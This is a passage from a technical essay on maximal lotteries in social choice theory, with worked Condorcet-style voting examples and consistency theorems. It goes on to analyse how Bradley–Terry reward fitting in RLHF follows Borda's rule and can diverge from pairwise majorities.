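If there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery gives it a probability of 1. Suppose W is the Condorcet winner and p is a lottery that gives some probability to other alternatives. W has a positive margin over each of them and a margin of zero over itself, so its expected margin over p is positive. Therefore p loses to W and is not maximal. The lottery that always picks W is maximal because nothing beats W.

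The converse holds when there are no tied pairs. A lottery that always picks x is maximal only if no alternative beats x. Without ties, x must then beat every other alternative, which makes it the Condorcet winner. So the group needs no random draw exactly when there is a Condorcet winner, and the maximal lottery extends Condorcet's principle to cases where there isn't one.

The lottery picks an alternative that beats every other with certainty, even if the others form a cycle. In the earlier example, it always picks the fourth alternative, D, which beats A, B and C by 31 to 29 each.

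The result can change abruptly when a majority reverses. All 33 voters who prefer A to B rank them next to each other, so any of them can swap the two without changing how either compares with C. If four do so, B beats A by 31 to 29. B is then the Condorcet winner, and its probability rises from 25 to 100 per cent.

With only three changes, A and B tie at 30 votes each. B is then unbeaten, so picking B with certainty is one maximal lottery, but there are others. C must have zero probability, because it would lose heavily to B. A can have any probability up to 24/34, or about 71 per cent, because up to that point B's win over C makes up for A's loss to C. The group needs a further rule to choose among these lotteries.

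### Larger sets of alternatives

With more alternatives, finding a maximal lottery is a linear program, a problem in which we maximise a sum subject to linear equations and inequalities. The unknowns are the probabilities p(x) and a number v. We want to

maximise v

subject to

- Σ p(x) m(x, y) ≥ v for every alternative y, where the sum runs over x
- p(x) ≥ 0 for every alternative x
- Σ p(x) = 1.

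The first condition requires an expected margin of at least v against every alternative. By the copying argument, the largest possible v is zero, and any probabilities that achieve this value form a maximal lottery.

Standard software solves such programs quickly, and Brandl and colleagues note that the time needed grows only polynomially. Condorcet's method, as Guilbaud and Young understood it, requires finding the order that agrees with the most votes. Monjardet points out that this problem is NP-complete, so there is no known method that is fast in every case.

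The linear program can also give an alternative zero probability. It does so for E, the fourth alternative, which loses to A, B and C by 31 to 29 each and which Condorcet's instructions left unplaced. The lottery of 60, 25 and 15 per cent has an expected margin of 2 over E and zero over each of A, B and C, so it is still maximal. Any lottery that gave E some probability would lose to this one.

An alternative can have zero probability in the maximal lottery even if it beats one that has positive probability. Brandl and colleagues give an example with three voters, whose rankings are ADCB, CBAD and BDAC. A beats C, C beats B and B beats A, while D beats C but loses to A and B. Every margin is 1. The maximal lottery gives one third each to A, B and C, and its expected margin over D is (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or one third. Dasgupta and Maskin suggest an equal draw from the Smith set, which would give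 D a chance of one quarter because all four alternatives belong to that set.

### When there is only one maximal lottery

If the number of voters is odd and nobody is indifferent, there is exactly one maximal lottery, and it gives a positive probability to an odd number of alternatives. Brandl and colleagues credit these results to a 1997 paper by Laffond, Laslier and Le Breton.

The reason is that every margin between two different alternatives is then odd. Suppose p and q are both maximal. Neither can lose to the other, so their expected margin is zero. Let S be the set of alternatives that have a positive probability in at least one of the two lotteries. Each lottery has an expected margin of zero against both p and q, and no negative margin against any single alternative, so its margin against every alternative in S must be zero. This gives one equation for each alternative in S, and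 p and q both solve all of them.

The coefficients of these equations form a square table of margins, with zeros on the diagonal and odd numbers everywhere else. If S has an even number k of alternatives, the determinant of the table is odd, because replacing every odd number with 1 does not change whether the determinant is odd or even, and the new determinant is 1 − k. An odd determinant is not zero, so the only solution sets every probability to zero, which is not a lottery. S therefore has an odd number of alternatives. Leaving out any one of them gives a table of even size, whose determinant is again odd. The equations therefore fix the ratios between all the probabilities, and since the probabilities add up to 1, p and q are the same lottery.

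The result does not cover the sixty voters, because their margins are all even numbers. Their lottery is still unique, as the calculation for a cycle of three showed. With three alternatives and no ties, the maximal lottery is always unique, because there is either a cycle or a Condorcet winner.

With four alternatives and an even number of voters, several maximal lotteries can exist even without ties. Suppose A beats B and C by 2 votes each, B beats C by 4 and D by 2, C beats D by 10, and D beats A by 4. McGarvey's construction produces these margins with 24 voters. One maximal lottery gives A 25 per cent, B 50 per cent and D 25 per cent. Another gives A 62.5 per cent, C 25 per cent and D 12.5 per cent. Both have an expected margin of zero against all four alternatives, and so does any mixture of the two.

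Such coincidences are rare when margins can take any value. Brandl considers random games in which each payoff is drawn independently from a continuous distribution symmetric about zero, such as a normal distribution. With probability 1, such a game has a single maximal lottery, and every set with an odd number of alternatives is equally likely to be the set the lottery uses. With three alternatives, A, B and C each have a 25 per cent chance of being the certain winner, and the lottery mixes all three in the remaining 25 per cent of cases. With ten alternatives, only ten of the 512 sets of odd size contain a single alternative, so a certain winner appears about 2 per cent of the time. Under impartial culture with many voters, ten alternatives have a Condorcet winner about 51 per cent of the time. This figure is higher because consistent rankings make an alternative's margins over its rivals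 rise and fall together.

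## Fishburn and after: the case for and against maximal lotteries since 1984

Fishburn (1984), in *Probabilistic Social Choice Based on Simple Voting Comparisons*, gave conditions on a group's preferences between lotteries that justify drawing the winner from a maximal lottery. He also showed that the draw never produces an alternative y if there is another alternative x that every voter prefers to y. Such an x beats y and does at least as well as y against every other alternative. A lottery that gave y some probability would therefore lose to the same lottery with y's probability moved to x.

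Fishburn let the payoffs be any function of the margin that treats wins and losses symmetrically. This covers both the version that uses the margins themselves and Kreweras's version, which counts only who wins each pair.

### The rediscoveries

According to *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026), three groups independently rediscovered Kreweras's version in the 1990s. The political scientists Felsenthal and Machover came first, in a 1992 article on whether to put Condorcet's voting procedure into practice. In 1993 the economists Laffond, Laslier and Le Breton studied the alternatives that have a positive probability, which they called the bipartisan set, a name suggested by the game theorist Roger Myerson. A group can use this set as a shortlist without drawing lots, and it can be smaller than the Smith set. In 1995 the mathematicians Fisher and Ryan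 studied the patterns of majorities for which every alternative has a positive probability.

In 2010 the computer scientists Rivest and Shen went back to basing the lottery on majority margins and recommended it for real elections. They thought it would probably be easier to implement than instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place votes.

In 2015 Miroslav Dudík and co-authors used the same idea in machine learning, for problems where a program repeatedly picks two options and learns only which one won. There may be no option that beats all the others, so they had the program look for a "von Neumann winner", a lottery that wins at least half the time against any option. This is a maximal lottery based on chances of winning instead of numbers of voters.

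### Merging two electorates

In *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015) proved that two conditions single out the maximal lottery. One is population-consistency, which requires that if two separate electorates choose the same lottery, they also choose it when they vote together. Otherwise an organiser could change the result by dividing the voters into districts.

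Maximal lotteries meet this condition because the margins of two electorates are added when the electorates merge. If a lottery's expected margin against every alternative is at least zero in both electorates, it is also at least zero in the merged one.

Kreweras's version does not meet it. Suppose 16 new voters join Condorcet's sixty, with 7 ranking ACB, 7 ranking BAC and 2 ranking CBA. Their majorities cycle in the opposite direction, so A, B and C would have equal chances in each electorate on its own. But in the merged electorate, A beats B by 40 to 36 and C by 39 to 37, so A wins with certainty.

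No deterministic rule can meet this condition and always elect the Condorcet winner, as Young and Levenglick proved in 1978. The sixty voters are enough to show why. Whichever alternative the rule picks from their cycle, we can add a second group in which that alternative is the Condorcet winner, but the merged electorate has a different Condorcet winner:

| Choice of the sixty voters | Second group | Condorcet winner of the second group | Condorcet winner after merging |
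|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 ACB, 12 CAB | A | C |
| B | 7 BAC, 5 ABC | B | A |
| C | 5 CBA, 3 BCA | C | B |

If the rule picks B for the sixty voters, for instance, the 12 voters in the second row also choose B, so all 72 together should choose B. But among the 72, A beats B by 38 to 34 and C by 37 to 35. Declaring a tie doesn't help, because every alternative in the tie leads to the same contradiction. The maximal lottery avoids it because the sixty voters choose a mixture of 60, 25 and 15 per cent, which none of the second groups chooses.

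### Copies of an alternative

The other condition, composition-consistency, applies when an alternative has variants so similar that every voter ranks them next to each other. Adding such variants must not change the probabilities of the other alternatives, and the variants must divide their joint probability as they would if they were the only alternatives.

Suppose B comes in two versions, B₁ and B₂, and 40 of the 60 voters prefer B₁ to B₂. The maximal lottery still gives A 60 per cent and C 15 per cent. B₁ gets the remaining 25 per cent, because it would win a vote between the two versions. If no voter cares which version wins, any division of the 25 per cent between them is maximal.

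Borda's rule meets population-consistency, since each alternative's scores from the two electorates add up, but it fails this condition. Suppose someone nominates A₂, an inferior version of A that all sixty voters rank just below A. A gains 60 pairwise votes, bringing its score to 118, while B gains only 27, bringing its score to 96, so A overtakes B. A reward fitted to comparisons in the standard way has the same weakness, because it follows Borda's order.

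Plurality voting has the opposite problem. If A's 23 supporters split 12 to 11 between two versions of A, B wins with 19 first-place votes.

### Why only the maximal lottery meets both conditions

No deterministic rule satisfies both conditions, even if it need not elect Condorcet winners. The theorem assumes that a small change in the electorate can always break a tie. Without this assumption, a rule could meet both conditions by always declaring all the alternatives tied.

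With two alternatives, the conditions lead to majority rule. With three, they force the rule to include the Condorcet winner among its choices when the six rankings have nearly equal numbers of voters. Suppose A is the Condorcet winner in such an electorate. We can divide the voters into three groups, after multiplying the whole electorate if necessary:

- In one group, every voter ranks A and B next to each other. Both tie with C, and at least as many voters prefer A to B as B to A.
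- In another, every voter ranks A and C next to each other. Both tie with B, and at least as many voters prefer A to C as C to A.
- In the remaining group, every voter ranks B and C next to each other, and both tie with A.

Composition-consistency puts A among the choices of each group, and population-consistency then puts it among the choices of the whole electorate.

We repeat the argument with the sixty voters. We add the same large number of voters with each of the six rankings, which makes the electorates nearly balanced and leaves the margins unchanged. If the rule picks B from the cycle, it must pick B again after the second group joins, and it must also pick A, which is then the Condorcet winner. The same is true of every electorate close to this one, so no small change can break the tie.

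With lotteries, the two conditions no longer conflict, and Brandl, Brandt and Seedig prove that the maximal lottery is the only rule that meets both. Their proof uses a similar idea. If a rule chose a lottery that was not maximal, they could construct a range of nearly balanced electorates in which the rule gave several alternatives equal probability, even though one of them was the Condorcet winner. The rule would also have to choose that winner with certainty, and no small change to the electorate could remove this contradiction.

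Both conditions are necessary. A lottery calculated from the cubes of the margins meets composition-consistency but not population-consistency. The theorem also requires an unlimited supply of possible alternatives. Brandl and Brandt (2026) report that, with a finite supply of at least five, another rule can meet both conditions and sometimes choose lotteries that are only approximately maximal.

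### Arrow's conditions for lotteries

Arrow proved that no rule can rank the alternatives while meeting his conditions. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017; published in *Econometrica* in 2020) applies his conditions to preferences between lotteries. It keeps independence and the Pareto condition and treats all voters equally, but does not require preferences to be transitive.

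A group usually needs transitive preferences, or at least preferences without cycles, to guarantee a best choice. If it can also choose any lottery over the alternatives, other assumptions are enough. Brandl and Brandt assume that slight changes to two lotteries do not reverse a preference between them. They also assume that someone who prefers each of two lotteries to a third prefers any mixture of the two to the third. A further technical condition makes preferences symmetric.

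With at least five alternatives and a sufficiently wide range of possible preferences, only one rule remains. Each voter must prefer the lottery more likely to give her the better alternative when we draw once from each, and the group must compare lotteries by their expected margin. The group's best choice is therefore a maximal lottery.

Brandl and Brandt illustrate this with 100 delegates who are dividing a budget. A majority prefers proposal A to B by a margin of 40, B to C by 10 and C to A by 10. The maximal lottery gives A and B one sixth each, C two thirds and a fourth proposal, D, nothing. Instead of drawing lots, the delegates can use these fractions as weights to average the proposals. The resulting budget is 25 per cent for education, 26.7 for transport, 30 for health and 18.3 for the military.

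The result depends on a particular assumption about voters' preferences. A voter with the ranking ABC must be indifferent between getting B for certain and an equal chance of A or C, even if she thinks C would be a disaster. If voters instead compare lotteries by expected utility, Arrow's impossibility holds again, except when each voter only divides the alternatives into good and bad.

Such preferences can also be circular even when the voter's ranking is consistent. Suppose she ranks four alternatives in the order A, B, C, D. She prefers C for certain to a lottery that gives A 40 per cent and D 60 per cent. She prefers that lottery to one that gives B 60 per cent and D 40 per cent, but she prefers the second lottery to C for certain. Brandl and Brandt cite Butler and Pogrebna's experiments as evidence that people choose this way. Those experiments make the assumption more plausible for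 some choices, but they do not show that we should ignore how much a voter fears C.

### Leaving a decision to chance

Brandl, Brandt and Seedig accept that a lottery would be highly controversial in a US presidential election. They consider it better suited to small decisions that a group makes often, such as where colleagues eat lunch or which song a radio station plays next. Over many draws, each alternative wins about in proportion to its probability.

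They also point out that the maximal lottery uses chance only when there is no Condorcet winner, and then usually mixes few alternatives. In simulations by Brandl, Brandt and Stricker with 21 alternatives and 501 voters, it gave a positive probability to 2.87 alternatives on average. The simulations treated all divisions of the voters among the possible rankings as equally likely, which tends to make cycles too common. Felsenthal and Machover saw nothing unfair in the lottery but doubted that every society would accept it, although ancient Athens chose officials by lot.

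Another objection is that a majority may want to replace the lottery even before the draw. Brandt (2017), in *Rolling the Dice*, notes that this can always happen when there is no Condorcet winner. For the three voters with the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, the maximal lottery gives each alternative a probability of one third. The first two voters would prefer a lottery that gives A one third, B one half and C one sixth, because each is more likely to get a better alternative from it than from the maximal lottery.

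The original lottery is still maximal because the third voter loses twice as much, measured by these chances, as either of the others gains. The expected margin includes the size of each voter's advantage, while a vote between the two lotteries counts only how many voters prefer each. So the maximal lottery gives the group a stable choice only if its members agree to compare lotteries by expected margin.

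### More support and a lower chance

An alternative's probability can fall when a voter ranks it higher. Among Condorcet's sixty voters, two rank the alternatives BAC. If one of them moves A above B, A's margin over B rises from 6 to 8. A's probability falls from 60 to 57.1 per cent, B's falls from 25 to 23.8, and C's rises from 15 to 19.0, although no voter has changed C's place in her ranking.

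This happens because A now beats B by a larger margin. The lottery has to draw C, which beats A, more often to avoid losing to A on average.

This has a limit. Let p be the maximal lottery before the votes change and q the one after. Since q cannot beat p before the change and p cannot beat q after it, the change cannot favour p over q. So if voters only move A above B, A's probability cannot fall relative to B's. In the example, the ratio stays at 12 to 5.

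The same argument applies when one more voter takes part. If she judges lotteries by which is more likely to give her the better alternative, she cannot prefer p to q, so she never gains by staying at home. Brandl contrasts this with Hervé Moulin's theorem that no deterministic rule can both always elect the Condorcet winner and protect voters from losing by taking part.

### Strategic voting

Voters can still gain by misreporting their preferences. Any of the 23 voters with the ranking ABC can raise A's chance by pretending to prefer B to A, which reduces A's margin over B:

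| Voters who switch from ABC to BAC | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| 1 | 63.2% | 26.3% | 10.5% |
| 2 | 66.7% | 27.8% | 5.6% |
| 4 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

One or two such voters make their favourite more likely and their last choice less likely. With four, B becomes the Condorcet winner and A has no chance. The strategy is therefore risky for voters who don't know the exact margins or can't coordinate.

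Brandl, Brandt and Stricker prove that the version based on margins is open to strategic voting whenever each possible ranking has at least one voter and every alternative loses to another. But if there is a Condorcet winner, no single voter can gain by misreporting her ranking, even if she could create a cycle. This result again assumes that, of two lotteries, she prefers the one more likely to give her the better alternative.

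Kreweras's version is harder to manipulate, because one voter can rarely reverse a majority, but it can give an unpopular alternative a large chance of winning. In an example from the same paper, 49 voters rank the alternatives CAB, 48 rank them ABC and 3 rank them BCA. Kreweras's version gives B a one-third chance, although 97 of the 100 voters prefer A to B. The version based on margins gives B a 4 per cent chance.

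### Changing the list of alternatives

If an alternative with zero probability withdraws, the rest of the lottery stays the same, but the withdrawal of any other alternative can have a large effect. In the example with sixty voters, A's chance rises from 60 to 100 per cent if C withdraws, and C's chance rises from 15 to 100 per cent if B withdraws. A rule could avoid these outcomes only by sometimes letting the minority win between two alternatives.

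Composition-consistency also gives no protection against a near-copy of an existing alternative. Suppose 54 of the sixty voters rank a new version of A just above the original. The other six, who had the ranking CAB, put the new version above C and leave the original below C. The new version beats A by 60 to 0, B by 33 to 27 and C by 31 to 29, so it wins with certainty. Six voters' views of a revision can therefore remove the need for a lottery, though this could be a reasonable response to a better proposal.

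*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) shows that a slightly different mix of user groups can also change the lottery, even when every majority still prefers the same option. It proposes a lottery with the best worst-case result across a range of plausible mixes, which gives up some performance on any one mix for stability.

### Letting a randomly drawn voter decide

Random dictatorship is a simpler lottery. The group picks one voter, with equal chances for all, and adopts her favourite. With Condorcet's sixty voters, A has a 38.3 per cent chance of winning, B 31.7 per cent and C 30 per cent.

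The main advantage of random dictatorship is that no single voter can gain by lying about her favourite. Allan Gibbard's 1977 work implies that, with at least three alternatives, random dictatorships are the only rules that have this property for every utility function that fits a voter's ranking and never choose an alternative that everyone likes less than another. Several voters acting together may still gain by lying.

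Random dictatorship is population-consistent, and adding copies of one alternative does not affect the others' chances. However, it fails composition-consistency because only the voters who put an alternative first decide among its variants. Suppose A comes in two versions, and all 23 of A's supporters prefer the first version while the other 37 voters prefer the second. The first version then gets all of A's probability, although most voters prefer the second.

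Random dictatorship also ignores every preference below first place. In Condorcet's first election, which has the same first-place counts, C is the Condorcet winner, so the maximal lottery chooses it with certainty, while random dictatorship still gives it only a 30 per cent chance.

With only two alternatives, a group can choose between majority rule and a proportional lottery, which gives each alternative a chance equal to its share of the votes. Fishburn and William Gehrlein (1977) compared the two and found that each has attractive properties the other lacks. If 33 voters prefer A and 27 prefer B, majority rule satisfies 55 per cent of them. The proportional lottery satisfies 50.5 per cent on average, because it chooses B 45 per cent of the time. But if the same group votes repeatedly and always divides the same way, the 27 never get what they want under majority rule or the maximal lottery,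 which agrees with majority rule when there are only two alternatives.

In *Randomized collective choices based on a fractional tournament*, Sprumont (2025) extends the proportional lottery from pairs to larger sets. He finds several rules for doing so that treat the alternatives equally and make choices consistent with drawing a ranking at random. Unlike random dictatorship, these rules need only the share of voters who prefer one alternative to the other in each pair.

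## Fitting one reward to many people's comparisons

A maximal lottery uses the margin of every pairwise vote. Developers who train a language model on people's preferences usually reduce the votes to one number for each response instead. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

### From comparisons to a trained model

In RLHF, a language model writes two responses to a prompt, such as a user's question, and an annotator says which is better. Developers collect many such comparisons from many annotators, but these cover only a small part of the possible pairs of responses.

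Next, the developers fit a reward model, a function that gives each response y to a prompt a number r(y). They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Under this model, the probability that an annotator prefers y to z is

σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function.

Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time, and a response whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73 per cent of the time. The difference between two rewards is the logarithm of the odds that the first response beats the second. If 60 per cent of annotators prefer y to z, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and y's reward should be higher by log 1.5, which is about 0.41. Only differences matter, so we can shift all the rewards by the same amount to make them add up to zero.

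When an annotator prefers y to z, that comparison adds

log(1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z))))

to the loss. This is close to zero if y's reward is far above z's, and large if it is far below. The developers choose the rewards that make the total loss as small as possible, which are also the rewards that make the annotators' choices most probable.

In the last step, the developers train the language model to write responses with high rewards, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. If the starting model gives response y with probability π₀(y) and the trained model gives it with probability π(y), the training maximises

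Σ π(y) r(y) − (1/β) Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)).

The first sum is the expected reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the model has not changed and grows as it moves away from the original. A larger β reduces the penalty for moving away. The optimal model gives each response y a probability proportional to π₀(y)e^(βr(y)).

The value of β can matter more than the size of a majority. Suppose 31 of 60 annotators prefer A to B and the starting model gives each answer half the time. With β = 1, the trained model gives A 31/60 of the time, which is the proportional lottery. With β = 10 this rises to 66 per cent, and with β = 100 to 99.9 per cent. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a near-tie like this to show that RLHF without the penalty always gives the majority's answer, however small the majority.

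### When a reward can agree with every majority

Liu and colleagues prove that if no pair is tied, a reward can give the higher number to the majority's choice in every pair exactly when there is no majority cycle.

One half of the proof is immediate. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the rewards would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. Longer cycles lead to the same contradiction.

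For the other half, suppose there is no cycle, and let each response's reward be the number of other responses it beats. If x beats y, then x also beats every z that y beats, because otherwise z would beat x and the three would form a cycle. Since x also beats y itself, x has the higher reward.

Ties can make it impossible to fit one reward if we also want tied responses to have equal rewards. If A beats B and C ties with both, C's reward would have to equal both A's reward and B's lower one.

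The theorem only requires a reward to get the winner of each pair right, and it doesn't guarantee that RLHF will find such a reward when one exists. The Bradley–Terry method also fits the reward to the size of each majority, which can produce the wrong winner.

### Shares that the Bradley–Terry model cannot match

Suppose 60 per cent of annotators rank three responses ABC and the other 40 per cent rank them CBA. Then 60 per cent prefer A to B, B to C and A to C. There is no cycle, and rewards of 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C agree with every majority.

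The Bradley–Terry model can't produce these shares. If A's odds against B and B's odds against C are both 1.5, A's odds against C must be 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, which means that 69 per cent prefer A to C. The best fit puts the three options in the right order but gets all three shares wrong, predicting about 57 per cent for each of the first two pairs and 63 per cent for the third.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) expresses the requirement as a sum over any three responses: the log-odds of the first against the second, plus those of the second against the third, plus those of the third against the first. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each term is a difference between two rewards, so the rewards cancel and the sum is zero. In the example, the sum is 0.41 + 0.41 − 0.41 = 0.41. For Condorcet's sixty voters, all three terms are positive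 and the sum is 1.38.

### Why the fitted rewards follow Borda's order

When the shares do not fit the model, the Bradley–Terry fit has to settle the conflict somehow, and it does so in the same way as Borda's rule. Suppose annotators compare every pair equally often and each response can have any reward, whatever the others have. Let p(y, z) be the share of annotators who prefer y to z. This pair contributes

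−p(y, z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)) − (1 − p(y, z)) log σ(r(z) − r(y))

to the loss. If we raise r(y) slightly, the contribution changes at the rate σ(r(y) − r(z)) − p(y, z), which is the predicted share minus the actual one. At the minimum, these rates must add up to zero over all of y's rivals, so

Σ σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ p(y, z),

where both sums run over every z other than y. The right-hand side is y's Borda score divided by the number of annotators. The fit therefore predicts each response's total correctly, even if it is wrong about every pair.

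If we add ½ to both sides, as if y were also compared with itself, the left-hand side becomes F(r(y)), where F(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(z)) over all responses z. F is the same function for every response and increases with t, so a response with a higher Borda score has a higher reward.

This result is older than language models. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation for the totals to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on tournament results. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and Anderson and co-authors stated the link with Borda's rule in 2009. Siththaranjan and co-authors later applied it to RLHF. Without the penalty for drifting, the trained model always gives the response with the highest Borda score.

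### One reward for the sixty voters

If each of Condorcet's sixty voters compares every pair, the fitted rewards are 0.20 for B, −0.04 for A and −0.16 for C. They predict these shares:

| Preference | Actual share | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 55.0% | 43.9% |
| B over C | 70.0% | 58.9% |
| C over A | 58.3% | 47.2% |

Each prediction is 11.1 points too low. The errors must be equal because the fit predicts each response's total votes correctly. If it predicts too few votes for A against B, it must predict too many for A against C by the same number, and so on around the cycle.

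Ranking by these rewards therefore gives the wrong winner in two of the three pairs, whereas Condorcet's order, BCA, does so in only one. The fit is also only slightly better than guessing. Its average loss per comparison is 0.685, against 0.693 for a model that predicts 50 per cent every time and 0.659 for one that predicts the actual shares.

The rewards differ only slightly, but training can magnify the differences. With β = 10 and a starting model that gives the three responses equally often, the trained model gives B 90 per cent of the time, whereas the maximal lottery would give it 25 per cent of the time.

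### The choice of pairs

Annotators never compare every pair of responses that a model could write. If one of the three pairs is missing from the sixty voters' comparisons, the fit has only two shares to match, and it can match both exactly. The missing pair then decides which response comes first:

| Missing pair | Fitted rewards | Prediction for the missing pair | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
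| A and C | A 0.42, B 0.22, C −0.63 | 74% prefer A to C | 42% |
| A and B | B 0.68, C −0.17, A −0.51 | 77% prefer B to A | 45% |
| B and C | C 0.29, A −0.05, B −0.25 | 63% prefer C to B | 30% |

*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) uses a cycle of this kind to argue that RLHF depends too heavily on which comparisons are in the data. Developers would not see the problem in the training loss, because the reward fits the pairs they have perfectly. If the shares followed the Bradley–Terry formula, any two pairs would give the same three rewards, so the missing pair would not matter.

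How often each response appears matters too, even if no pair is missing. Suppose the two responses in each comparison are independent draws from some distribution. Halpern and colleagues show that the rewards then follow each response's chance of winning against a rival drawn from the same distribution. For the sixty voters, this gives three cases:

- A has the highest reward if more than 25 per cent of the drawn responses are B and fewer than 15 per cent are C.
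- B has the highest reward if more than 15 per cent are C and fewer than 60 per cent are A.
- C has the highest reward if more than 60 per cent are A and fewer than 25 per cent are B.

These thresholds are the probabilities in the maximal lottery. Each response has an expected margin of zero against that lottery, so all three rewards are equal if the responses appear in these proportions.

### How a Condorcet winner can lose

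Borda's rule can rank another response above a Condorcet winner even when there is no cycle, so the fitted rewards can too. Suppose three annotators rank the responses ABC and two rank them BCA. A beats both B and C by 3 to 2, so it is the Condorcet winner, and all five annotators prefer B to C. But B has 7 pairwise votes and A has 6, so Borda's rule ranks B first. The fitted rewards are about 0.62 for B, 0.31 for A and −0.93 for C. They predict that 58 per cent of annotators prefer B to A, although 60 per cent prefer A.

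Liu and colleagues give the same example with different labels. Their theorem implies that a reward agreeing with all three majorities exists, but RLHF does not find it. A model trained with almost no penalty will always give B.

### Replacing the labels with the majority's choice

Developers can avoid this outcome by taking a majority vote on each pair before they fit the reward. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent systems do this and treat the minority's labels as noise. After the vote, every share is 1 or 0, so a response's Borda score becomes the number of contests it wins, and ranking by that number is the Copeland rule.

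With the five annotators, A wins two contests, B one and C none, so A comes first. The Copeland rule always puts a Condorcet winner first, because such an option wins every contest and each rival loses at least one. If there is no cycle, the rule gives the full majority order. The proof of Liu and colleagues' theorem above uses the number of contests won as the reward.

The majority vote discards the size of each majority, so a result of 31 to 29 counts as much as one of 60 to 0. Among the sixty voters, A, B and C each win one contest, so they get equal rewards. When there is no cycle, the fit has no finite solution, because doubling rewards that are already in the majority order always lowers the loss. The rewards keep growing until the developers stop training or penalise large rewards.

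Xiao and co-authors (2025) studied data in which only one annotator judges each pair. According to Dong and colleagues, the study found that RLHF then respects pairwise majorities and picks the Condorcet winner. This agrees with the reasoning above, since a single label is always the majority label for its pair, and the fit depends on how many contests each option wins.

But a single annotator can easily disagree with the majority of a larger group. Suppose we pick one of the five annotators at random for each pair. A wins both its contests 36 per cent of the time, B wins both its contests 40 per cent of the time, and the labels form a cycle the remaining 24 per cent. So B has the highest reward more often than A does, even though A is the Condorcet winner among the five. A reward model that generalizes across similar prompts also pools the labels of different annotators, which may bring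 back Borda's order.

### The case for Borda's order

B may be the better choice for the five annotators, since all of them rank it first or second, while two rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda's rule as favouring widely acceptable responses over divisive ones. They also report the usual criticism, that it can favour bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

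B's advantage comes entirely from its wins over C. Condorcet objected to this kind of advantage in the example of Peter, Paul and Jack. Young's defence of counting such wins applies when a question has a correct answer and the annotators are unreliable judges. For matters of taste, the case for counting them depends on how much we value compromise. Halpern and colleagues also report that, in the worst case, Borda's rule can lose more of the annotators' total satisfaction than a maximal lottery does.

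Kim and colleagues object that neither method gives groups of annotators influence in proportion to their size. Random dictatorship does, but developers cannot implement it from pairwise shares alone, because these do not show how many people rank each response first. The sixty voters include 23 who rank the alternatives ABC and 8 who rank them CBA. If eight of the ABC voters switched to BAC and all eight CBA voters switched to CAB, every pairwise count would stay the same. But the number of voters ranking A first would fall from 23 to 15, and the number ranking B first would rise from 19 to 27.

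### Agreement on the best response

If a model gives only one response, the reward has to rank the best response first, but the order of the others may not matter. A cycle among the others is then harmless. Liu and colleagues give an example in which D beats A, B and C with 53, 52 and 51 per cent of the votes. A beats B and B beats C with 51 per cent each, and C beats A with 54 per cent. No reward agrees with all these majorities, but D has the highest Borda score, so the Bradley–Terry fit ranks it first.

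This does not always happen. If 31 of Condorcet's sixty voters put D first and 29 put it last, D is again the Condorcet winner, but its Borda score is 93 and B's is 98. The fit puts B first because B beats C by a large margin. The only guarantee is that a Condorcet winner does not come last, because it wins more than half of its pairwise votes and the average response wins exactly half.

Agreement on the best response is also less useful if the penalty for drifting is strong. The trained model then still gives the other responses some of the time, and their rewards affect how often.

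### Many versions of the same response

A language model can write the same answer in many ways. Earlier, an inferior copy of A was enough to move A ahead of B in Borda's order. Paraphrases can change the order even if nobody prefers one version to another. Suppose the sixty voters are evenly split between any two versions of the same response and otherwise vote as before:

| Versions of A | Versions of B | Versions of C | Highest reward |
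|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | B |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | C |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | A |

Adding versions of A helps C, because C beats each of them. In the second row, C has a Borda score of 158, B has 150 and each version of A has 148. Halpern and colleagues point out that a model's responses tend to cluster around a few answers, and that the number of versions of each answer depends on how developers sample and filter responses as well as on human preferences.

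Procaccia and co-authors propose a remedy. It represents each response as a point in a space where similar responses are close together, and weights the response by the share of the space that is nearer to it than to any other response. The weight of a comparison is the product of its two responses' weights. If A, B and C cover equally large regions and the four versions of A divide theirs equally, each version gets a quarter of A's weight, and B comes first again. With a small penalty on large rewards, the method guarantees that adding a sufficiently close copy of a response barely changes the existing rewards.

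The guarantee depends on how we measure similarity. It also assumes that the voters' preferences change gradually between nearby responses. This assumption fails if two responses are close together but one contains a "not" that reverses its meaning.

### Rejecting a unanimous preference

So far, each response could have any reward. A real reward model calculates rewards from features of the responses, so changing the reward of one also changes the rewards of others. Halpern and colleagues report that Ge and co-authors proved a theorem for rewards that are a weighted sum of fixed features. Under a wide range of loss functions, including the Bradley–Terry loss, the fitted reward can rank y above x even though every annotator prefers x to y. Borda's rule always ranks x above y in this case, because x gets at least as many votes as y against every other response and also wins their direct contest.

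In the following example, responses differ in length and clarity. Sixty per cent of annotators like long responses, 40 per cent like short ones, and all of them care a little about clarity.

| Response | Length | Clarity | Place for the 60% | Place for the 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Q | 1 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| R | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| S | 11 | 5 | 1 | 4 |

Q is as long as P and clearer, and everyone prefers it. But if annotators compare all six pairs equally often, the best reward of this form is roughly 0.046 × length − 0.022 × clarity, which gives P a higher score than Q.

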